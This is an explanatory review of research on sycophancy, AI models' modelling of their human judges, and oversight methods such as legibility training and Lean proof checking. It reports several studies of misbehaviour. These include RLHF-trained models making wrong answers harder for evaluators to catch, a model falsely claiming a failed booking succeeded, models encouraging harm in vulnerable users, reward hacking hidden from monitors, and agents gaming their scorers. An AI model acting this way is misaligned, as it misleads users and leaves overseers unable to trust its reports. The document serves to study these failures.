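Sycophancy requires only a simple human model. The model reads the user's view from the conversation and gives it too much weight. Some weight is reasonable, because users often know things that the model doesn't. The right amount depends on how reliable the user is:

odds after hearing the user = odds before × P(user says this if true) / P(user says this if false)

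Suppose an assistant has read the shop's code and puts the odds at 10 to 1 that the bug is in the loop rather than the reader. The programmer blames the reader, and programmers choosing between two such places are right three times in four. The programmer is therefore three times as likely to blame the reader when the reader is at fault as when the loop is, so the odds in favour of the loop should fall to 10 to 3. The assistant should be less confident but still name the loop.

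A sycophantic assistant agrees with the programmer that the fault is in the reader code rather than the loop. It might have greatly overestimated the programmer's reliability and changed its own estimate, or its estimate might still favour the loop while it repeats the programmer's answer. Both failures produce the same answer, but a probe for the truth could help only in the second case.

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by adding a user's view to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. A change can show that the model uses information about the person judging it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2025 study in which some models complied with illogical medical requests every time, and another study in which models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented.

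Longer conversations seem to make the problem worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that each further turn gives a model another chance to move toward what the user seems to prefer. The paper suggests that models treat a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong. This inference would be sensible if people mostly asked for reconsideration after mistakes, but an overseer who questions a correct answer just to check it may get a wrong one.

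Much of the evidence on the causes of sycophancy concerns training data. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people judging chatbot replies were more likely to prefer those that matched their own views, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Runjin Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that pushing the internal vectors of two small models in a particular direction made their answers more sycophantic. This shows that researchers can control the tendency, but it doesn't show whether the model still represents the right answer while it agrees with a wrong one.

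### Higher approval without better answers

A judge's approval can also rise because the judge misses more mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF.

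Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about stories, and ten students with Python experience judged programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The question-answering model learned from two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. Evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for a program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

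| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

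A model can learn this behaviour without representing its judges. Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, so it favoured programs that pass simple tests, and the evaluators happened to write similar ones. The researchers had built the knowledge of how people check code into the reward. The experiment can detect training that makes errors harder to find, but it can't show whether the model predicts what an evaluator will check.

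Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a certain cue. The probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. This may be because the model didn't represent its wrong programs as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. If so, Mallen and colleagues' success with "Bob" may be weak evidence about detecting errors that arise in ordinary training.

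In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll strongly criticized the main result. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off early, leaving too little information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When they ran the experiment themselves, the trained model chose the same answer letter for almost every question.

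Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the experiment with the task-specific reward model. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

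In a reply published with a version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that such cuts are common in training software, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. That is a fair reason to give the judge too little information, but not to withhold the story from the model that has to answer. A model that can't find the answer can increase its reward only by arguing better. The study is therefore good evidence about training in which neither the model nor the judge has the text needed to answer, but weak evidence about RLHF in general.

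*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a test about selling products, the training also increased unsupported claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and "paltering", which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

### Different behaviour for different users

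Users who give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up have often revealed a good deal about themselves first, unlike most people who judge its answers in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to use such information. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training, on the approval of simulated users over several rounds.

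In one setting, the user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to rate the conversation badly if the model mentions an error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the model learned to express strong agreement with a user's political opinions, which it inferred from how they phrased their question.

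The clearest evidence that a model can use information about its judge came from therapy-style conversations. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but vulnerable users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Background details in the prompt hinted at which kind of user the model was talking to. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. Two users with almost identical problems got opposite advice because the prompt described their characters differently.

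A model that had only copied errors would not distinguish between users this way. But the experiment doesn't show that the model reasoned about why someone was easy to influence. The effect didn't depend on the exact difference between the two groups, and it remained when the prompt no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible. Any detail that predicted approval could have worked as a cue, much as Bob's name did in Mallen and colleagues' work.

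Williams and colleagues found the behaviour difficult to remove. Even when standard safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they reduced it only a little, but they improved the model's scores on safety tests. When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change from the original model. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

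The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the rules for what those users would approve of. The study shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study by Williams, accept that optimising for users' feedback has caused such failures in practice. Their criticism concerns evidence about paid evaluators, whom the model usually has no information about. The GPT-4o case confirms that training on users' approval can make a model's answers worse. It doesn't show that the model treated vulnerable users differently,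 since the flattery was widespread enough for many people to notice.

### Reasoning about the grader

Models that reason in text sometimes write about how someone will test or score their work. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training sometimes wrote out plans to make a program's tests pass without solving the task. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without stating its plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published that September, noted that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Recognising a test is easier than predicting what a grader will accept, but it is enough to make a model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

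The agents that worked on weak supervision also looked for weaknesses in how the researchers scored them. On a set of maths problems, they found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, which let them score well without using the supervisor's labels. On a coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. They also reran their methods with different random settings and kept the runs that happened to score best. No practical limit on how often they could check their scores prevented this. These agents were modelling a scoring procedure rather than a person, but a model could exploit a person's habits of judgement in similar ways.

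Written reasoning is useful but unreliable evidence of such behaviour. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models reason privately before replying to a user. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The model's training had not included this private reasoning, so training its answers had also changed how it explained them. An overseer who looked only for stated plans to please the user would have missed most of these cases.

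### Stated beliefs and decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that the most capable models they tested usually acted in line with what they said, so their answers were a reasonable guide to their decisions. They tested models on three tasks, with 500 cases each: deciding whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, working out whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

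For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for decisions, some of which they framed as bets or described in terms of the cost of each kind of error. They then tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

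log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of the belief

The constants α and β are the same for all cases of one type of decision, so only the belief can explain why the model treats two patients differently. For the best models, the researchers could infer the belief from some answers and use it to predict others well, even for a type of decision or a subject they had left out when fitting the formula.

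They next asked how much of this predictive power a single stated probability would provide. They measured predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing:

share recovered = (concordance from the stated probability − 0.5) / (concordance from all other answers − 0.5)

If using all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. The share was over 90% for the best models. In weaker models, the stated probability predicted decisions less well, and decisions depended more on wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the same decision was framed as a bet.

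This is good evidence that a capable model's stated beliefs are connected to its decisions. It doesn't show that the beliefs are true, or that they are the model's own best estimate. A system that always worked out what a human would conclude, then reported and acted on that conclusion, would be just as consistent. The models also had little reason to say something they would not act on, because no user stated an opinion and nobody rewarded the answers. A similar test in which the user first stated an opinion would show whether sycophancy changes a model's decisions as well as its statements.

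The probability a model states also depends on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Someone who wants to know which probability an assistant is acting on should therefore ask in the same conversation, after it has reasoned.

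### Describing the judge to the model

If a model learns to adapt its answers to its evaluator, developers might be able to use this by telling it who the evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator who rewarded it, including the evaluator's weaknesses. When the model is in use, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model will attribute the flaws in its training to the flawed evaluators and answer well for the ideal one.

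They tested this with sums of two one-digit numbers. A user proposes an answer, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's "suggestibility" s:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, the user's suggestibility, s, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the user is wrong, honesty gets more reward if s is below 1, and agreement gets more if s is above 1. Averaged over the whole range, the rewards are equal, so a model that isn't told s gains nothing by correcting the user. A model given a label for s can learn when honesty gets more reward. The labels ranged from 33% to 100% suggestible in training, but Harris and colleagues used a label of 0% for the test.

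The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, nine times with each kind of label. Before training, it judged 52.6% of the sums correctly and wrongly approved the user's answer in the other 47.4%. Since about half the users' answers were wrong, it approved roughly 95% of the wrong ones.

| Training | Judged correctly | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Labels in random order | 48.4% | 47.6% |
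| Correct labels | 73.8% | 21.6% |

Correct labels clearly helped on average, but the model remained sycophantic in three of the nine runs. The comparison with random labels shows that the benefit came from the labels' information about the evaluator. When the researchers varied only the label, the average rate of wrong approvals across all nine runs rose as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. The researchers could therefore detect the AI's model of the evaluator directly, because they had deliberately trained the AI to form one.

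The result is weaker evidence that a model can generalise to a better judge than any it has seen. Half of the training range already rewarded honesty more than agreement, so the model had learned to correct users when evaluators were only moderately suggestible, and a label of 0% required it to continue that pattern.

The other experiment is a stricter test, because none of its training examples came from an unbiased evaluator. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, with a label for each viewpoint. They then asked it to write for an evaluator who favoured neither side. Its answers to matched pairs of political questions were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. But the original model, before any training on slanted texts, scored 82.0% with the same instruction. The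 labels therefore prevented some of the damage from biased training but did not make the model fairer than it was originally. Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the improvement because the AI system that scored the results came from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts.

The method depends on the quality of the descriptions. If a description misses one of the evaluator's weaknesses, the model may still learn to exploit it. Harris and colleagues argue that describing how people gave feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. That seems right for known weaknesses such as a preference for agreement, but developers can't describe a weakness they haven't noticed.

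A model might also treat the ideal evaluator as fictional and keep tailoring its answers to the kind of people who trained it. Harris and colleagues expect it to take the description seriously to some extent, because labels were informative throughout training, though they say they are uncertain. In the diamond vault example, the label would have to describe a judge whom no camera trick could fool, even though such tricks could have fooled every judge in the system's training.

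## Whether modelling humans helps or harms oversight

Evaluation-conditioned training gives an AI system more information about the people who judge it. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant argued instead for research on powerful AI systems that know as little about people as possible. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They offered their arguments as reasons for caution and said other considerations might outweigh them.

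### Less independent audits

Suppose developers want an AGI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They first test it on data from made-up cities, and its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if the system knows about transit but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have tailored the design to win over its reviewers, who have only their own judgement to rely on.

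Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student's mark reflects their knowledge if they studied the subject, but their ability to pass exams if they studied past papers instead. In the second case, a higher mark is weaker evidence of knowledge.

An independent audit is a check on an output that the system producing it was not optimised to pass. The value of any audit depends on how much more often good designs pass it than bad ones:

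odds that a design is good after passing = odds before × P(passes if good) / P(passes if bad)

Suppose 10% of the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so the probability that an approved design is good is 90/135, or 0.67. If the system learns enough about the reviewers to get 50% of its bad designs approved, the reviewers approve 90 good ones and 450 bad ones, and the probability falls to 0.17.

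Knowing about people might also improve the designs, since people will use the transit system. But if half of the bad designs pass, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% to bring the probability back to 0.67.

An audit isn't fully independent even if the system doesn't model humans. When developers reject a design, debug the system and try again, they favour versions whose faults they can't see. If a system produces only bad designs and each has a 5% chance of approval, developers who test ten versions have a 40% chance of approving at least one. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that aims at human approval, because developers apply it far less often.

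The fall to 0.17 assumes that the system uses its knowledge of reviewers to get bad designs approved. Training on people's approval can have the same effect even if the system doesn't model those people, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the simplest tests. Removing human models would therefore eliminate only one cause of misleading audits.

### Bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. Even developers with a sound theory of how to make AGI safe might implement it wrongly. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, so errors in a system that knows what people value could do more harm. In an extreme case, a sign error might make a system pursue the opposite of its goal. A puzzle-solving system would then merely avoid solving puzzles, but one built to satisfy human preferences would work against them. Outsiders could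 also try to control a system that cares about human values by threatening what people value.

A good psychological model of people makes it easier for an AI system to hack into secure systems, hide activity from its overseers and manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. For example, an assistant might predict that the programmer will reject `last_day + 1` unless they see which days the loop visits. Based on that prediction, it could print the days, or it could instead offer the patch that corrupts the daily figures.

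The experiment by Bo and colleagues supports this argument, since instructing their chatbot to go along with students' mistaken beliefs was enough to remove nearly all of its benefit.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry, though less, that a detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and that modelling people might produce parts of a system that have their own goals.

### What overseers can detect

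By 2021 Garrabrant thought the strongest reason to avoid human models was one the 2019 essay had left out. He said in a published conversation with Rohin Shah, who had led the 2019 work on learning people's biases, that with perhaps 20 years of effort researchers might learn to tell from a system's internal workings whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether its thinking about people was honest or manipulative. If he is right, overseers can't enforce a ban on manipulative thinking alone and would have to ban all thinking about people.

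Such a ban would restrict AI to subjects such as physics and engineering. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that systems restricted this way would be much easier to make safe. He saw a small but significant chance that they would also be useful enough to secure a good future, perhaps by inventing technology that makes safer approaches possible.

Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and less on whether its feedback comes from people. Developers could use human feedback to train an excellent physics system that models people very little, but a marketing system has to model them in detail however they train it.

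Garrabrant pointed out that some training methods ask people to judge a system's reasoning as well as its results. Judgements of reasoning reveal how people think, whereas a physics result can be right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. Shah accepted this and weakened his claim. Using made-up figures, he suggested that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only 1% more.

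Shah still wanted people to judge a system's reasoning, because a system that gets feedback only on its results might reach them by methods nobody would accept. Judging the reasoning could greatly improve safety, even though it teaches the system about its overseers. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different in kind for him to say confidently which was greater.

Shah also doubted that a system's ignorance of people would keep it safe for long. A physics system somewhat more capable than people might know too little about them to deceive them. A far more capable one pursuing more resources would benefit from learning about people, and might do so quickly. Garrabrant agreed that systems ignorant of people could only be a temporary measure. Both thought the plan was unlikely to work, but Garrabrant was also pessimistic about the alternatives and wanted researchers to explore several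 approaches.

Later evidence suggests that even Garrabrant's easier distinction may be hard to draw in language models. Sahin and colleagues found that one model uses many of the same attention heads to represent a person's outdated belief and an outdated copy of a Python list. An overseer who blocked those heads to stop the model from tracking beliefs would probably also make it worse at programming. The result comes from short stories and a single small model, so larger systems may separate the two more clearly.

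### Withholding information about people

Developers could try to prevent a system from modelling people by giving it no information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in a virtual world that a program generates, instead of on text and video made by people. The chess engine Leela learned in a similar way, by playing against itself.

It can be hard to give useful work to an AI that does not model humans. Chess has exact rules, but a transit system has to suit the people who use it. If the AI can't model what they want, someone has to turn the task into a precise specification, and such specifications usually leave out things people care about. Even a system that could prove any theorem would not show anyone how to use the theorems to make the world better.

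Tasks also expose a system to information about people. A puzzle reveals something about its designer, and the requirements for a transit system reveal much more. It is also hard to tell when a system has learned about people, because it can predict them fairly well without having a model of them. Even the chess engine Leela matches over 40% of human moves, because people are also trying to find good ones.

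Garrabrant compared making sure that an AI system doesn't model people to making sure that a credit-scoring system doesn't use race. Developers can train a second model to guess applicants' race from the scoring system's internal state, and penalise the scoring system when the guesses succeed. Overseers would need a much better version of this method to detect thinking about people. As with similar proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, the system might learn to hide its model of people instead of doing without one.

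The greatest practical obstacle to avoiding human models is that today's most capable general systems learned from human text. Developers who withheld it would lose much of what makes these systems useful. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system should model people either very well or not at all. Shah preferred to steer AI toward work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This would limit how much systems need to know about people without removing human text from their training.

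### AI that reasons as its users do

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues argue for building more human reasoning into AI. They want developers to be able to make systems that reason as a user would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning truthfully. They argue that for high-stakes decisions, such as who receives a donated kidney, some people may not trust any other kind of AI to act for them.

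Keswani and colleagues base their case partly on oversight. Users want to understand an AI's reasons so that they can predict where it will fail, and familiar reasoning should take less effort to follow. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether it does, but they cite related evidence, such as a study in which dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own.

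They also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI. One can't explain how it reached its answer. Another explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign. The third also explains itself accurately, and its designers made it reason like "a thoughtful, informed person". They told participants to assume all three were equally accurate.

Most participants (86.6%) could imagine situations in which they would prefer the third kind. A statistically significant majority preferred it for five of 16 specific uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail decisions and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. In more detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough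 time and information, and another quarter rated this very desirable.

The survey shows what people want under favourable assumptions, but not whether human-like reasoning helps them catch mistakes. The descriptions may also have influenced the answers, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound better than "foreign". Keswani and colleagues accept that accuracy matters greatly and that a much more accurate system might be preferable. They also note that language models' written reasoning often misrepresents how the models reached an answer. An explanation can therefore sound like the user's own thinking and still give a false account of the model's reasoning.

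Human-like reasoning could also weaken an audit even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. If an AI reasons as its reviewers do, it will tend to make the same mistakes they would, and the reviewers will be more likely to approve them. In the transit example, this too would raise the share of bad designs that pass above 5%. Keswani and colleagues partly address this by aiming to model how people reason when they are calm and rested, and by suggesting that users could mark biases they want the AI to avoid. These measures help with errors people recognise when they see them, but not with errors that come from ignorance.

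Designers also have to decide how closely an AI should copy its user. Many existing models of human choice add up weighted factors, but people often said in interviews that they used rules with thresholds. Military medics said they would let a colleague with a different tolerance for personal risk make decisions about patients, but medics who ignored group membership often would not delegate to a colleague who put their own group first. An AI may therefore need to match some parts of a person's reasoning exactly and others only roughly.

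Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why such systems must be less accurate. They cite a method, which several of them helped develop, designed to capture the shortcuts people use when making decisions (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*).

Modelling the user can help even when the AI doesn't reason like them. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) discusses how theory of mind could affect how an assistant works out a person's goals, adapts its conversation and responds with empathy. It could also affect cooperation, competition and moral judgement in groups. Street sees opportunities and risks in each area. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) adds the risks that models will invade people's privacy and that groups of AI systems will become misaligned together.

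### Training for answers people can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a less capable judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

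Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other over several rounds. A small "verifier" learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger "prover" wrote solutions in one of two roles, set by its prompt. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from both kinds of solution.

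This training aims for two properties:

- completeness, meaning that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them
- soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it

In the transit example, completeness raises the 90% and soundness lowers the 5%. Neural networks can achieve these properties only approximately, but the verifiers became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

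However, the same network also learned to deceive. Its sneaky solutions contained subtler errors in later rounds, and people caught fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Unlike the verifier, these people had not been trained on earlier attempts to fool them. Only the prompt determined which role the prover played, which is an example of the closeness to manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about.

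The verifier did not improve when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, an AI that reasons much like its overseers might also be better at fooling them.

The method also reduced accuracy, an effect known as the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the checkable model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer.

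Kim and Lee tested the idea with small models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Separating solving from translating removed almost all the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator then had to produce an argument for a wrong answer, so the method relies on the verifier to reject those arguments. The translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer, since only the final answers must match. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, but it doesn't provide the truthful account of the AI's reasoning that Keswani and colleagues want.

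### Planning what others will believe

A system can also mislead its overseers without saying anything false, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, a study from June 2026, tested whether models can plan actions that give others particular beliefs. The model had to do this by moving people and objects around a building, without telling anyone anything. One goal was to make Liam believe that Ava was in the break room. Some goals required true beliefs and others false ones, including beliefs about what someone else believed.

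The researchers gave six models 600 tasks set in five places, including a hospital and a hotel. They also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed. The table shows results for the four stronger models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
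| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 was the only model to do better than the 40 human participants, who used a drag-and-drop version of the tasks. The other three models understood the stories at least as well but were much worse at acting on that understanding. An overseer who tested the models only with questions would have missed the difference in their ability to mislead. These models date from 2025, so current ones are probably more capable.

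Every model was more successful at bringing about true beliefs than false ones. The researchers call this a good sign for alignment, because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. This is weak reassurance, because creating a false belief requires the model to stop someone from seeing the truth, so the gap reflects that added difficulty and not a preference for honesty. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model in the study.

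The study supports the claim that a model can use the same ability to inform people and to mislead them. It doesn't show that a model would choose to mislead anyone, because the researchers set every goal. The characters also went wherever the model sent them and took no other actions, whereas a real overseer could look around or ask for more evidence.

### Machine-checked proof

People's approval matters much less when a program can check the work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step.

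On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released no version for people to read. Even so, Lean's users were able to certify it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for confidence:

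1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

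Claude learned from human text and knows a great deal about people, but that knowledge doesn't help it get a false step past these checkers. Suppose again that 10% of a system's proofs are good, and that a checker passes 90% of the good ones but only one in a million of the bad ones. A proof that passes is then good with probability 0.99999, however well the system understands mathematicians.

Verification by the proof checker Lean is not necessarily an independent audit, because developers may have used Lean's feedback to train the model to pass. That training is safe only if Lean rejects every incorrect proof, so the main danger is a flaw in Lean. Lean has had at least one bug that allowed it to accept a false proof. Running several checkers written in different programming languages reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

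People also have to check that the code proves what its authors say it proves. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to do this in a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but readers who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume it did.

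Torres points out that a valid formal proof doesn't explain why a theorem is true. An AI that explains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to mathematicians will need a good model of what they know and which steps will confuse them. It could still mislead them about how the argument works, but a bad explanation would not make the theorem less certain.

### Tasks that allow such a check

A formal check requires someone to state the goal in precise mathematical terms. *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that these goals can be ordinary theorems or claims that hardware, software or network protocols behave correctly. For example, the Lean project's website describes how Amazon Web Services verifies Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers build a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that it has certain security properties. Because the proof covers only the model, they then run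 the model and the real software on the same inputs to test whether they behave the same way.

The shop's sales program would also allow such a check. The specification could require each day's figure to equal the sum of that day's sales, and the monthly total to equal the sum of the daily figures. The corrected loop would pass even if the programmer still believed that a range includes both endpoints. The patch that adds the sales of the 31st to those of the 30th would fail. But if the specification covered only the monthly total, that patch would pass too.

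| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement means what they think it means |
| Fixing the sales program | Whether the code meets its specification | Whether the specification covers everything the shop needs |
| Designing a transit system | Whether two trains could ever occupy the same section of track | Whether the routes, costs and disruption are acceptable |
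| Advising someone on a moral dilemma | Very little | Almost everything |

Experiments and measurements can also check work without relying on approval, though with less certainty. A bridge design that looks good to reviewers can still fail a load test. For many other tasks, people have to rely on their own judgement. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists five obstacles to supervising advanced AI: limited expertise among reviewers, biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

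An AI could also help write the specification, and would probably do this better with a good model of what people want. The people who approve the specification would then face the same problem as the transit reviewers, since it might look right to them and still leave out something they need. But they would have much less to read than 17 million lines of proof.
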